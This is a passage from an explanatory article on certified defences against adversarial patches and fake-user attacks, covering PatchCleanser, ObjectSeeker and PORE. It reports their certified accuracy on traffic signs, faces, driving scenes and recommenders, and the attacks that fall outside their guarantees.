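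Before PatchCleanser, the best method certified only 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser's accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still treats PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for images with a single label.

The main drawback is computing time. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, far above the 100 milliseconds that driving perception typically allows. A faster version took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images. *CertMask* (2025) proposes a set of masks that makes the work of certification grow in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. It leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

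A weaker guarantee, that the system will raise an alarm when a patch could cause a wrong answer, is easier to give. Minority Reports, one method that gives this guarantee, reached 74.3% on ImageNet in Xiang and colleagues' tests. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to images that the model misclassifies even without a patch. But an attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can stop the system from giving any answer, which is a serious problem for a driverless car.

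### Traffic signs and faces

PatchCleanser certifies very few traffic signs unless the classifier has special training. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* tested it on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With two ordinary classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of signs. When PatchCleanser masks the centre of a sign, it hides the symbol that distinguishes that sign from others. Without the digits, for example, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With the classifier that had the 1.7% result, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

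The paper's remedy, training the classifiers on signs with two masks over them, often near the centre, raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for one classifier and 60.0% for the other. The better classifier's accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7% with the defence running. The defended system was 85.7% accurate against patches made for the undefended classifier. Its accuracy against the best possible patch within the limits must therefore lie between 60.0% and 85.7% on these test images. The patches were digital, and certifying one image required 666 runs of the classifier.

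Certificates for face recognition are less developed. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists certified patch defences, including PatchCleanser, that come from general image classification. In principle, PatchCleanser could protect a one-to-one check if "accept" and "reject" were the two labels. The system would have to reject an impostor and accept the genuine user under every pair of masks. Masks large enough to cover glasses would also hide the eyes, so many genuine users might fail.

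Certificates against small pixel changes also do not cover attacks that generate a new face, such as the one that usually fooled the certified model described earlier.

### Guarantees for object detectors

An object detector identifies several objects at once, so a single agreed label is not enough. DetectorGuard, an earlier defence, checks the detector's output with a robust image classifier and raises an alarm if the detector seems to have missed an object. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) instead try to find the object despite the patch, without needing to know the patch's size or shape in advance.

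ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. It blanks out each side of each line in turn, which makes 120 masked images, and runs the detector on each one. Any line that misses the patch gives one masked image without it, in which the detector may find the object or the part that remains visible. ObjectSeeker then adds the detections from the masked images to those from the full image and merges duplicates, so a patch cannot simply suppress the detection of an object found in a patch-free part of the scene.

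The next table shows certified recall, the share of objects that the defence is guaranteed to detect, on street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. The attacker may use one square patch covering 1% of the image. Neither column includes a guarantee that the object gets the right label.

| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.6% | 24.2% |
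| Near the object | 49.0% | 8.3% |
| On the object | 10.3% | 0.7% |

ObjectSeeker is much better in every row, but the last row matters most for stickers on signs and patterns on clothes. When a patch is in the middle of an object, any line that cuts off the patch also cuts off much of the object. Even the 10.3% relies on a lenient criterion, which counts detecting any part of the object and accepts a box that fills the entire image. If a car detects only that a pedestrian is somewhere ahead, it can brake but cannot steer around them.

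The guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects. A patch that creates a false object could still make the car brake, and every additional masked image gives it another chance to do so.

A version with ten lines in each direction took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. On eight cards with smaller images, it took 40 milliseconds and lost almost no certified recall for distant patches.

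### Recommenders trained on random groups of users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses random samples of users much as PatchCleanser uses masks. It trains many recommenders, each on a small random group of users, and combines their suggestions by vote. If fake users are rare, many groups contain none. PORE guarantees that at least $r$ of the $N$ items on a user's list stay there, whatever ratings up to $e$ fake users give.

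Suppose a platform has 10,000 genuine and 100 fake users, and each group has 50 members. The chance that a group contains no fake user is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{49}\frac{10{,}000-i}{10{,}100-i}\approx 0.61$$

An attacker can therefore influence at most 39% of the votes. Suppose that, without an attack, 80% of the recommenders relevant to a user vote for film A and 5% for film B. Under attack, A keeps at least 0.80 × 0.61, or 49%, while B gets at most 0.05 × 0.61 + 0.39, or 42%, so A stays ahead. If A had started with 60%, it could keep as little as 37%, and its lead would not be guaranteed. An attacker who wants to replace several items has to divide the 39% among them, so part of a list can be safe even when its weakest items are not.

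Larger groups are more likely to include a fake user, although they make each recommender more accurate. With 500 users per group, only 0.6% of groups would contain no fake users.

Jia and colleagues trained up to 100,000 recommenders, partly because each one makes suggestions only for the users in its own group. In the example above, each user is in only one group in 200. On MovieLens 1M without an attack, 26.3% of the ensemble's top ten recommendations were films the user had rated, compared with 27.0% for a single ordinary recommender. The certified figures fell as the number of fake users grew, and the guarantee can disappear if there are many of them.

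PORE protects the quality of the list, but a dishonest seller needs only one place on it. If the guarantee keeps seven of ten items, the other three places are open to the attacker. Jia and colleagues leave to future work the problem of limiting how many users would see a promoted item. The calculation also assumes that the initial ratings include none from fake users, which may not be true on a real platform. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) studies a related guarantee for networks to which an attacker adds new nodes, such as fake accounts in a network of users and items.

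### Attacks outside the limits

An attacker can get around a valid proof by breaking its assumptions. Against PatchCleanser, a patch larger than the operator expected may not fit under any single mask, and two patches far apart need two masks. PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker can both handle two patches by combining masks, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Zheng and colleagues describe the resulting increase in computation as a major obstacle to using ObjectSeeker more widely.

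In *Adversarial Background* (2025), Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues went further and spread a pattern over the whole scene. In simulation, the pattern lowered a detector's recall for people by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker's theorem is still correct, but it requires a masked image free of the pattern, and here every part of the image contained some. In a physical test on a 70-inch monitor, the pattern prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

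### How useful are the guarantees?

The strongest argument for certificates is that experts have often broken defences that had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. A correctly calculated certified accuracy holds against any attack within the stated limits, including new ones, so an operator does not have to guess whether the testers tried hard enough.

The objection is that real attackers rarely keep to these limits. They can wear a patterned shirt, generate a new face or promote a single product. Defences without guarantees can also do better in ordinary tests. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, NutNet scored 84.0 and ObjectSeeker 68.9 when the attacker used two patches, a lead only slightly smaller than with one patch. That comparison favours NutNet, because the attacker had not adapted to it.

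Some limit is unavoidable, since no detector can find an object that the attacker has completely covered. Xiang and colleagues point out that their proofs allow any pixel values inside the patch, even ones that a printer or camera could not reproduce, so the certified figures may understate robustness to physical patches. A certificate is most useful where something else keeps attacks within the limit it assumes. A large sticker on a road sign may attract attention and get removed, and strict registration checks can keep the number of fake accounts low. Clothes have no similar constraint, because an attacker can cover a whole shirt with a pattern almost as easily as add a small patch.
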